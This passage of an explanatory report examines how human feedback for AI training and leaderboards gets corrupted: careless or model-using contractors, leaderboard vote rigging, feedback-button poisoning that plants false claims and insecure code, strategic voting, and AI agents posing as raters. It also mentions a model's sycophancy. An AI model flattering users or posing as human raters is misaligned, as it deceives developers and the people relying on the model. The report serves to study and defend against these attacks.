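|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | People the developer or vendor accepts | Developer or vendor | Yes |
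| Comparison sites | Anyone | User writes the prompt, site picks two models | No |
| Feedback buttons | Anyone who uses the product | User writes the prompt, model writes the answer | No |

Some dishonest raters want to save effort or earn more and don't care what the model learns. Others want to change the model's behavior or raise its ranking. The second group can do more damage with the same number of people. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of the pool is dishonest. If the dishonest raters click at random, A still wins with 64% of the votes. If they all choose B, A gets 49% and loses.

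### Contractors who submit nonsense or use a model

In 2025 the magazine Inc. published an investigation based on internal documents from Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to produce training data. It covered Bulba Experts, a program in which experts in various fields were supposed to help train Google's AI. According to Futurism, contributors flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024 with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Many still got paid. Techmeme's *Internal docs*, a short summary of the investigation, describes the contributors as unqualified contractors working on Google's Gemini.

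This happened in a real training program, and pay is the obvious motive. It is unclear how many false preference judgments reached Google. A careless choice between two answers looks the same as a careful one, so it is harder to notice than gibberish.

Contractors who feel underpaid have an extra reason to rush. Futurism mentions accusations of wage theft against Scale, and SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI faces probe* (2025) reported that the US Department of Labor was investigating the company's pay. Metz's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale by June 2025. The news came days after Meta invested in Scale, but OpenAI said it had been winding the work down before that deal.

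Scale AI also left clients' confidential training materials in Google Docs that outsiders could open and in some cases edit, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). Anyone who edited a set of instructions could have influenced every rater who followed them, which would have been much more efficient than submitting false ratings one at a time. However, the reported failure was careless storage, not sabotage.

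For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen some they believed a language model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

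The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers or workers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate was 30 to 40%.

All of these figures concern written answers. The 44 researchers most often recognized model use by its writing style or by unusually fast completion, with 64% mentioning each. A rater who asks a model which of two answers is better and then clicks on that one leaves no writing to examine, and could hide the speed by waiting a minute before clicking.

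Such a rater might look better than an honest one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 165 crowdworkers with language models on text-classification tasks from published research. The models agreed with human coders more than the crowdworkers did. A developer who checks raters against trusted human answers could therefore reward people for copying a model. The resulting data might be accurate on factual questions, but they wouldn't record what different people prefer.

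Annotators sometimes use models with permission. Skywork expressly allowed its annotators to consult search engines and leading language models, and had models check some of the pairs in advance. The developer then at least knows where the judgments came from. If annotators don't disclose their use of a model, the developer may pay for human opinions but train its model on another model's opinions.

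Raters also often answer carelessly without using a model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, or 56%. It still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from about $41 to $93. This is one small study that describes its own vetting as inadequate, so the rate may be much lower in a well-run rater pool. There is even less public data on raters who lie about where they live or share an account.

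### Checking and removing raters

Of the 44 researchers who had seen model-written answers, 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of these had warned workers not to use models, slightly fewer had included attention checks, and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Since all 31 saw model-written answers anyway, we can't tell from these figures how often such measures work. Warning workers not to use models may also give some of them the idea of using one.

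The penalties were mild. Seventeen of the 44 rejected the submissions and 17 blocked workers, but only seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against anyone. A worker who wants easy money therefore risks fairly little by submitting model-written text. Researchers have reason to hesitate, though, because they can't reliably identify such text and might punish an honest worker who writes fluently.

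Removing unreliable raters can also change the data a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent annotators. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' ratings were skewed in particular directions. If they had been clicking at random, removing them should mostly have widened existing majorities.

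Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the problem to people who have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. A developer who filters for fraud will remove some of these people too, along with anyone who finds the question hard.

Asking raters to review their choices may not help either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A rater who misses a swap hasn't necessarily been careless, so failing this kind of review is poor evidence of cheating.

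### Recognizing anonymous models

Rigging a comparison site takes more effort than spamming a contractor program, but it can be more profitable because a high rank brings publicity and can influence funding and sales. AInauten points out in *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* that some of the companies also fund the site. Mousterou (2025) noted that people bet on the leaderboard through Polymarket, so outsiders can profit from rigging it too.

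The site's main protection is anonymity, because voters can't favor a model if they don't know which answer it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well this works. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time for every model they tried. The site already discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name, so they also looked for a way to identify a model from answers that don't name it.

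Researchers collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier to recognize one model by how often it used each word. With well-chosen prompts, often in mathematics or a language other than English, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. The voter chooses the prompt, so she can train a classifier for it in advance.

Those tests used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models. On a site with about 130 models, the target would appear in only about 15 of every 1,000 matches. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would spot it in about 14 of them, but would also wrongly flag about 49 of the other 985. The attacker would then often vote for the wrong model. Huang and colleagues assumed a 5% false-alarm rate when they estimated how many votes an attack would need.

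Newer classifiers make fewer mistakes. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognize answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shown one answer from the target and one from another model, it picked the target's answer 91%, 95% and 100% of the time, respectively, on prompts from the site's users. The real task is harder because the target is usually absent. In simulated attacks, the classifier reduced the number of matches an attacker needed by about 19% compared with older methods. Image generators also leave recognizable traces, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025).

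### How many votes move a ranking

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score and predicts the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two scores. It picks the scores that best fit all the votes. On the site's published scale, a 10-point lead means that the higher model should win about 51.4% of matches between the two. Neighbors on the leaderboard can be that close, so a small number of false votes can reverse their order.

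Huang and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million real votes on their own computers and added false ones. Their attacker votes only when a classifier detects the target, so she must go through many matches without voting.

| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Matches the attacker must go through |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
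| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

None of these changes required false votes equal to more than 0.2% of the real ones. But 206,000 matches would be a lot of traffic for a site's operators to overlook.

An attacker who can recognize every model can also help the target by voting against its rivals in matches where the target doesn't appear. Suppose the target and a rival have each played 1,000 matches, all against a third model, and the target won 510 and the rival 520. If the attacker adds 20 false votes for the third model against the rival, the rival's record becomes 520 wins and 500 losses, slightly worse than the target's 510 and 490, and the target moves ahead.

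In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this effect in a simulation with the same number of past votes, where a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. In one run, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. Cho and Kim also found that voting against competitors cut the number of matches needed by about 70%.

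Some manipulations don't require false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 stored votes on 55 models. For each model, they identified the language in which it did best relative to the other models, then added up to 10,000 matches in that language with results copied from real ones. Adding matches in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. A company could do the same by getting Hungarian speakers to use the site and vote honestly.

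Developers can also add models that their own model tends to beat but its rivals don't. Adding ten copies of the competitor that helped most moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Combining extra competitors with chosen prompts raised models by up to 45 places, although most gained far less and only nine rose by more than ten.

These effects are large, but the false or chosen matches made up as much as a tenth of a fairly small dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of such matches needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The site's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, but its specialized leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test data.

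A large number of votes doesn't fully protect a ranking, because the top models are often nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a ranking. The researchers chose those votes for their effect, which an outsider can't do, but a ranking that depends on so few votes could also change through random variation in honest votes.

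People who vote after a quick glance can distort a ranking without meaning to. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites an earlier study in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Surge AI accuses the site's voters of rewarding appearance over accuracy, though it has an interest in this criticism because it sells human judgments to AI companies.

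### Defending the leaderboard

None of these researchers tried to manipulate the live site. Huang and colleagues told its developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defenses, and Min and colleagues sent a warning that September. The site's operators stated in a note in Huang's paper that they weren't aware of any attempt to rig the leaderboard. An anonymous internet user has since boasted of rigging votes to win bets on the leaderboard. The operators pointed to their defenses, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the votes counted.

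The site already had bot detection, limits on how much each user could do and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. Huang and colleagues estimated what such measures would add to the cost of an attack:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + matches × cost per match + cost of the classifier

Without defenses, one account is enough and matches cost almost nothing, so the attacker's main expense is about $440 for the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for every match, at about $2.20 per match. Raising the fifth-placed model to the top would then cost more than $450,000. A developer promoting its own model could avoid most of that expense by hiding a watermark in the model's answers or recording everything the model writes.

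The site can also look for people with unusual votes. In tests on its data, Huang and colleagues easily detected an attacker who voted for her target and chose at random in other matches. They failed to detect her when her votes in those other matches followed the public leaderboard. They could detect her again by publishing slightly false scores and looking for voters who followed them, but this makes the leaderboard less accurate.

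Such checks wouldn't catch honest votes on Hungarian prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight and limiting how many similar models a developer can submit. They also tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by weaker models. Under this rule, the largest gain from added competitors fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

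Developers influence their results on the real site by testing models before release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically shifts each score by about 10 points in either direction. The highest-scoring version will then be rated about 15 points too high on average. Votes after release would correct this, provided the site didn't count the earlier ones.

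The Decoder reports that critics, including Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, want Arena to limit the number of model versions and keep all of them visible. Arena defends its integrity and rejects some of their claims. Selecting among versions is within Arena's rules and is not vote fraud. Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as disputed.

### Poisoned feedback from ordinary users

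Someone who wants to change what a model says, not just where it ranks, can try using the feedback button. Hillel and colleagues tested this on two small open models of about 7 billion parameters. In their scenario, a user can choose the prompt and the rating but can't write the answer. The user words prompts so that the model sometimes makes a false claim, then gives the answers that contain it a thumbs up.

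The researchers mixed 200 ratings of this kind with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a model on them. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions before training and in up to 65% afterward. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests wouldn't have noticed the problem.

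Diluting the planted ratings helped less than one might expect. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the planted ratings all push the model toward the same claim, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In the smaller runs, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were planted, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of answers after 200 planted ratings. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

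The effect also depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). With this method, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to their main results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

A product with millions of ratings would also dilute 100 planted ones far more than the experiment did, and its developer may discard repetitive feedback or limit each user's influence. Hillel and colleagues tested no commercial system and acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. The experiment shows that a small number of ratings can change a model if its developer trains on them unfiltered, but it doesn't establish that one person can change a major chatbot.

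Degrading a model's training overall takes far more false ratings than promoting one claim. Wu corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models, and the reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. The usual accuracy measure barely changed, so it would be a poor way to detect either kind of attack.

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets. The trolls didn't use ratings to do this, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone has deliberately changed a current model through its feedback buttons.

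Users can also teach a model bad habits without trying to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praises a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased, but training on that praise would reward the model for breaking the rules. Hillel and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o to illustrate the risk of training models on user feedback. Removing fake accounts wouldn't solve this problem, because real users enjoy flattery.

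Another defense is to limit the damage that false feedback can do, whoever gives it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) shows how to calculate a guaranteed bound on how far an attacker can shift a model that learns from a stream of data, even if the attacker adapts as the model learns. The researchers applied the method to a simple reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum of features. Large chatbots are far more complicated, so a developer can't yet assume the same guarantee holds for them.

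## What the civic cases predict for AI rater pools

In the documented cases, people who gamed rater pools mostly wanted money or a higher ranking. There is no well-documented public case of raters coordinating to change a major model's answers. The civic cases suggest where such a group would be most likely to succeed, but rater pools differ from electorates. Contracted raters are paid to judge assigned items and often have little stake in the result, while users of open platforms choose what to rate, and some care a great deal about the model's answers.

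### How large a bloc has to be

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that Arena uses for its leaderboard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how developers apply it to single answers, each with its own score r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If many people judge a single pair of answers and nothing ties the pair's scores to those of other answers, the fitted probability is the share of raters who chose A.

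If honest raters prefer A by 55 to 45, r_A is about 0.20 above r_B. If a bloc that always picks B then makes up 10% of the pool, A gets 55% of the other 90%, or 49.5% of all judgments. A's score drops to 0.02 below B's, so the fitted order reverses. In general, if a share p of honest raters prefers A, the bloc has to exceed 1 − 1/(2p) of the pool to reverse the order. At 70 to 30, that is about 28.6%.

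The last two columns of the table cover the case where only three people judge the pair and the developer keeps the majority verdict.

| Honest raters who prefer A | Bloc needed in a large pool | Chance A wins with three honest raters | Chance A wins if one of the three is in the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 51% | 26% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 57% | 30% |
| 70% | 28.6% | 78% | 49% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 97% | 81% |

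Even without a bloc, three raters often get a close question wrong. If two of the three belong to a bloc, they decide any question. If the bloc is 10% of the pool and the developer assigns raters at random, about 27% of trios will include at least one member, but only about 3% will include two or more.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the model. This discards the margin, so 49.5% for A becomes a win for B. Without the majority vote, the bloc would only have turned a small lead into a near tie.

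How much a near tie matters depends on the next stage of training. In an idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(β × score)

where β controls how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. With β = 1, the model gives answer A 55% of the time without the bloc and 49.5% with it. With β = 10, the figures are 88% and 45%, so the same false votes have a much larger effect.

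A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so a false label on one pair has little effect if honest raters have judged many similar pairs. The bloc's share of the labels on a whole topic matters more, and a topic can have few raters even in a large dataset.

### Five predictions

The table gives a rough level of confidence that each effect would appear in a pool that meets the conditions described below it.

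| Prediction | Contracted raters | Open platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Close questions with few raters flip first | High | High |
| Free choice of items helps coordinated groups | Low, unless raters can skip items | High |
| Raters can fake the viewpoints that software infers from their history | Moderate | Moderate |
| Quotas on self-reported traits invite false reports | High | Applies only if the platform sets quotas |
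| Recruiters paid by the head cut corners | Moderate | Applies only if the platform pays recruiters |

Close questions in a rater pool should be as easy to tip as close results in civic systems. In Elbląg, three more votes would have changed which project came first. On Community Notes, Selvam and colleagues found that a few added ratings could lift notes that were already close to the cutoff, but not those with very low scores. In a rater pool, this requires only that some raters lean the same way, whether from conviction, laziness or a shared misunderstanding, so paying raters and assigning their work doesn't remove the problem. Developers can avoid it by discarding close pairs, but the model then learns little from people about the questions on which they disagree.

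A researcher could test this on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses its data from 2,387 annotators. The researcher would change the choices of a random 10% of the annotators so that they always favored one side on a topic, then refit the reward model and see which verdicts reversed. The prediction could fail, because a reward model with shared parameters might also get a lopsided, heavily rated pair wrong.

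Coordinated groups need access to the items they want to influence. The five accounts in the UK election concentrated on 84 posts, and the Telegram appeals sent people to particular notes. Selvam and colleagues likewise assume that attackers can choose which notes to rate. Users of feedback buttons have even more freedom, because they can bring up the subject they care about as often as the site allows.

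Contracted raters mostly can't choose which items they judge, but they have some choice if they can skip items. Suppose a 5% bloc answers every question on a contentious topic while honest raters skip half of them. The bloc then supplies 5 of every 52.5 labels, or 9.5%, which is just enough to reverse a 55 to 45 preference among honest raters. A developer could measure the effect by hiring a group to push one answer, then letting half of the rater pool choose their items and assigning items to the other half. If the group shifts the verdicts equally in both halves, the prediction that choosing items gives a bloc more influence is wrong.

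Selvam and colleagues' simulated accounts faked a range of viewpoints, though only in an offline test. Faking viewpoints would matter for AI training only if a developer used rating histories to weight or group raters. Standard training pools the labels regardless of who gave them, so a rater would gain nothing by faking a viewpoint. But Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several recent proposals to learn the preferences of individuals or groups separately. A bridging rule for AI feedback, which would reward answers that opposing groups both like, would be an obvious target.

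Assigning items wouldn't stop raters from building a false history, because the simulated accounts built theirs by rating notes drawn at random. Contracted raters would even be paid to do so. Assignment helps only later, when the accounts need to rate the same target. The same strategy works against software that infers reliability. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to filter and weight the judgments of unvetted users by using known gaps in quality between models. A user could earn a high weight by choosing the better answer on routine questions, then use it on a question she cares about. Researchers could test for this by adding such simulated raters to an open dataset and counting how many it takes to change a verdict.

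Quotas probably tempt people to misreport their traits more in paid pools than in citizens' assemblies. Flanigan and colleagues found that volunteers for an assembly can improve their odds of a seat by claiming a scarce trait. A paid rater who falsely claims to be a nurse or a native speaker of Welsh may get better-paid work. She can do this without caring how the model behaves, as long as she can guess which traits the developer is short of and is fairly confident that nobody will check.

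The developer may also give extra weight to groups with few raters. Suppose people with a certain opinion are 20% of the population but only four of 100 raters, and the developer weights their answers to count for 20% of the total. If one of the other 96 raters falsely claims that opinion, her share of the total weight rises from 0.8% to 4%. The model then learns her views as those of a group she doesn't belong to. A developer can test for false claims by randomly varying whether its job advertisement asks for a trait. If many more applicants report the trait when the advertisement asks for it, some may be lying, although the advertisement may also have attracted more people who have the trait. Checking documents for a random sample of applicants from each version would show whether applicants were lying.

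The evidence on recruiters comes from two very different civic cases: the Irish recruiter who telephoned people instead of knocking on doors, and the advertisement that offered to pay canvassers in Kraków by the vote. Neither case shows that pay caused the irregularities. A vendor paid per annotator has a similar incentive to accept unqualified people, or the same person twice, even if it has no stake in what the model learns. The unqualified contractors in Scale AI's expert program fit this pattern, but the public accounts don't establish how the recruiters were paid.

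The prediction holds only if the buyer pays for quantity and rarely checks quality. A large developer could test it by randomly assigning some vendors to be paid per rater and others a fixed fee, then interviewing a sample of each vendor's raters. Recruitment errors matter because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, choosing who enters the pool already determines how much weight different people's preferences get.

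### Raters who vote strategically

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using voting theory to deal with such problems. They argue that developers who train on conflicting judgments are already making a collective choice, and should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. They also suggest learning from citizens' assemblies how to choose a representative group of raters, which would introduce the quota problem.

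In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 points out of 10 gives it a 0 to offset two other people's 6s. Exaggerating shifts the average, as in the Karlsruhe budget experiment, but here it does not change the median.

Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each answer, Bradley–Terry training of a reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, rather than by a median. This rewards raters who rank a strong rival to their preferred answer lower than they think it deserves.

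Suppose that in honest judgments A beats B by 55 to 45 and both beat a third answer, C, 80% of the time, and that the developer samples the three pairs equally often. A bloc that truly ranks the answers B, A, C, and reports that ranking, must exceed 9.1% of the pool to put B on top. If its members falsely claim to prefer C to A, they need only about 4.8%. With a 5% bloc making that false claim, A still beats B by about 52 to 48 in direct comparisons, but the model scores B higher.

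*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators become strategic agents once they understand the rule. Real raters would find the rule hard to exploit, though. A rater who wanted B to win would have to recognize A when it appears beside C, know that A is B's main rival, and expect to see enough of these comparisons to affect the result.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the model's final behavior. Each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons and may label them as if she had different tastes. The theory assumes that an answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and warmth, and that the raters represent the population. The developer wants the behavior with the highest average value across raters.

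One of their examples is easy to adapt to two raters, one who values only accuracy and one who values only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their labels cancel out on warmth. A's total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

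The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which all but one of the raters value only what A offers. B offers almost nothing that anyone values, but it has a lot of an irrelevant feature. The remaining rater gains very slightly from B and labels as if she valued the irrelevant feature as strongly as the theory allows. B wins, and nearly all the achievable benefit is lost. However, the example works because the other raters' preferences are weak. With 101 raters, each of the other 100 cares only 1% as strongly as the maximum. Such a pool is possible but hardly typical.

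Preventing manipulation entirely can also make the result much worse for raters overall. Without further assumptions, a method under which no rater can gain by lying can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k raters, or 1% for 100 raters. For example, such a method may have to follow a single rater even if her favorite answer is worthless to the other 99 and a different answer would have pleased all 100 almost perfectly. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries.

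Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that allows small gains from lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. Because the estimates contain errors, a rater may gain something by exaggerating, but the bound on that gain halves when each rater judges four times as many comparisons.

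These guarantees require that the model can adjust every feature independently, but a chatbot probably can't make its answers much shorter without also making them less thorough. The guarantees also require each rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of behaviors the model might learn. The method needs many comparisons from each rater, too. One part of the bound on lost benefit grows with the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. To keep that part constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

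The median also treats each account as a separate voter, so a man with 23 logins gets 23 votes. It lacks what Conitzer and colleagues call false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. They consider this property relevant to internet voting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring result about ordinary pooled training. In their model, which also assumes weighted sums of features, the trained system affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and following her choice. If honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, lying can't help a rater, because her false label changes the outcome only when she is the one picked, and then it gives her an answer she likes less. But real preferences are often weaker. A rater who mildly prefers B might honestly choose it six times in ten, and she can raise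 B's chances by choosing it every time.

The result also requires that training and real use involve the same mix of questions, and that the model's answers stay in proportion to the labels. When later training pushes hard toward the top-scoring answer, the model can give the answer preferred by a small majority nearly every time, and a bloc can again gain by reversing that majority.

Following a random rater has the same weakness as the strategyproof methods. If most people slightly prefer A but it would badly harm a few, the method will usually choose A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss was moderate on their four datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers) because people's preferences rarely conflicted in that way.

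### Carelessness may matter more

All this theory assumes that raters have preferences and think about how to advance them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether the answers they collect are preferences. A voting rule can't make labels meaningful if raters made them up on the spot.

The evidence suggests that contracted raters are more likely to submit nonsense than to vote strategically. A strategic rater has to care about the result, understand the training method and see enough relevant items, while a rater who submits nonsense only has to want to finish early. The documented failures in contractor programs look much more like careless work than strategy. Open platforms attract people who do care about the result, so strategy deserves more attention there.

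Careless raters can also form a bloc without organizing, if enough of them share a habit. Suppose honest raters prefer a short answer by 60 to 40, and a fifth of the pool always picks the longer one to save reading time. The short answer then gets only 48% of the vote. Raters who secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better may also vote alike, without knowing of each other.

Better pay rules can reduce carelessness in ways that a better voting rule can't. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies annotators who could accept an AI's output without checking it. It proposes random audits with a bonus, and in its basic model, effort is proportional to the audit rate times the bonus. Simulated annotators still made an effort when they responded only 25 to 75% as strongly as the model assumed, though real annotators might behave differently.

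An audit needs correct answers, but questions of taste have none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when there is no correct answer. In an output-agreement scheme, two people earn money if their answers match. This encourages them to pay attention, but friends can agree on their answers in advance, and a person with unusual tastes earns more by guessing what others will say. Kleine Buening and colleagues think paying for truthfulness is often impractical.

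### Which civic defenses carry over

Random assignment carries over well from civic systems to AI rater pools, and developers who hire raters can already use it. Suppose ten of 1,000 raters want to push an item toward a particular verdict, and five raters will judge it. If the developer draws the five at random, the chance that the group makes up a majority of them is about seven in a million. If raters choose their own items, the group can fill all five places. Under random assignment the group still supplies 1% of all labels, but it can't concentrate them on the items it cares about.

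Open platforms can use the comparison that X makes between requested ratings and all ratings. A developer could send a sample of its users' prompts and answers to assigned raters and look for topics where their ratings differ from the users' ratings. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove there was a campaign, because users may know more about their own questions than strangers do.

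Paid rater pools need stricter identity checks than Community Notes on X, because an extra account earns its owner wages in a contractor program but costs money on Community Notes. Developers can insist on strict checks because they have to know whom they are paying. But a passport check confirms only who opened an account, not who does the work. On open platforms, strict checks would drive away honest users, including some who ask about things they wouldn't want linked to their names.

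X's search for correlated ratings depends on accounts that rate many of the same notes. Randomly assigning items to raters makes such overlap rare. If 1,000 raters each judge 1,000 items and three raters judge each item, two given raters will share only about two items on average, which is far too few to tell whether they are working together.

A developer can solve this by mixing 50 or so common items into everybody's work. Those items would also help reveal raters who copy the same chatbot. A clever group would behave normally on any item it recognized as common, so the developer would have to replace the common items often. On questions of value, correlation is also weak evidence of cheating, because members of a religious minority may agree with each other far more than with anyone else. If the developer automatically removed such raters, it would lose the disagreement it had hired a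 diverse pool to record. Shared devices or identical timing would be better grounds for removal.

Publishing data as X does would be a bigger change for AI developers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that developers select, check and combine raters' judgments in very different ways, often giving only partial reasons or none. A useful release would identify each rater by a pseudonym and record which items they judged, when, and whether the developer had assigned them. Researchers could then remove suspicious raters' judgments, retrain a small reward model and see what changed.

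Publishing the data also helps attackers, just as X's public data helped Selvam and colleagues steer their simulated accounts, and prompts can contain private information. X has to publish while people are still voting on many notes, but an AI developer could wait until it has finished collecting data for a model, or let independent auditors see the sensitive parts.

### AI agents that pose as people

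Most of these defenses assume that acting like many different people takes some effort. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarizes an article in *Science* about groups of AI agents that keep separate identities and memories, vary their tone and adapt to the people around them. It describes synthetic consensus as the main danger. The article is a warning about what such swarms could do, and doesn't report one in a rater pool.

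AI agents would make an attack on a system like Community Notes cheaper. They could build the false rating histories for very little money, so the phone plans would be the main expense. They could also vary their wording, which the five accounts in the UK election did not do.

In a paid pool, the operator could profit by having agents do the work under dozens of names and collecting the wages. The developer would then be training its model on one system's judgments while believing it had hired a varied group of people. The operator wouldn't need any view about how the model should behave. If somebody later offered money for a particular verdict, the operator could deliver it through accounts that already had long and respectable histories.

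The defenses proposed in the *Science* article include looking for statistically unlikely coordination, testing platforms with simulated swarms, and verifying people without exposing their identities. Random assignment protects a pool in which 1% of the accounts are false, but if agents hold half of the accounts, it will select agents about half the time. A developer therefore has to limit the number of accounts per person before random assignment can help. Privacy-preserving verification could do that on open platforms, but it couldn't establish whether the account holder or an agent chose between the two answers.
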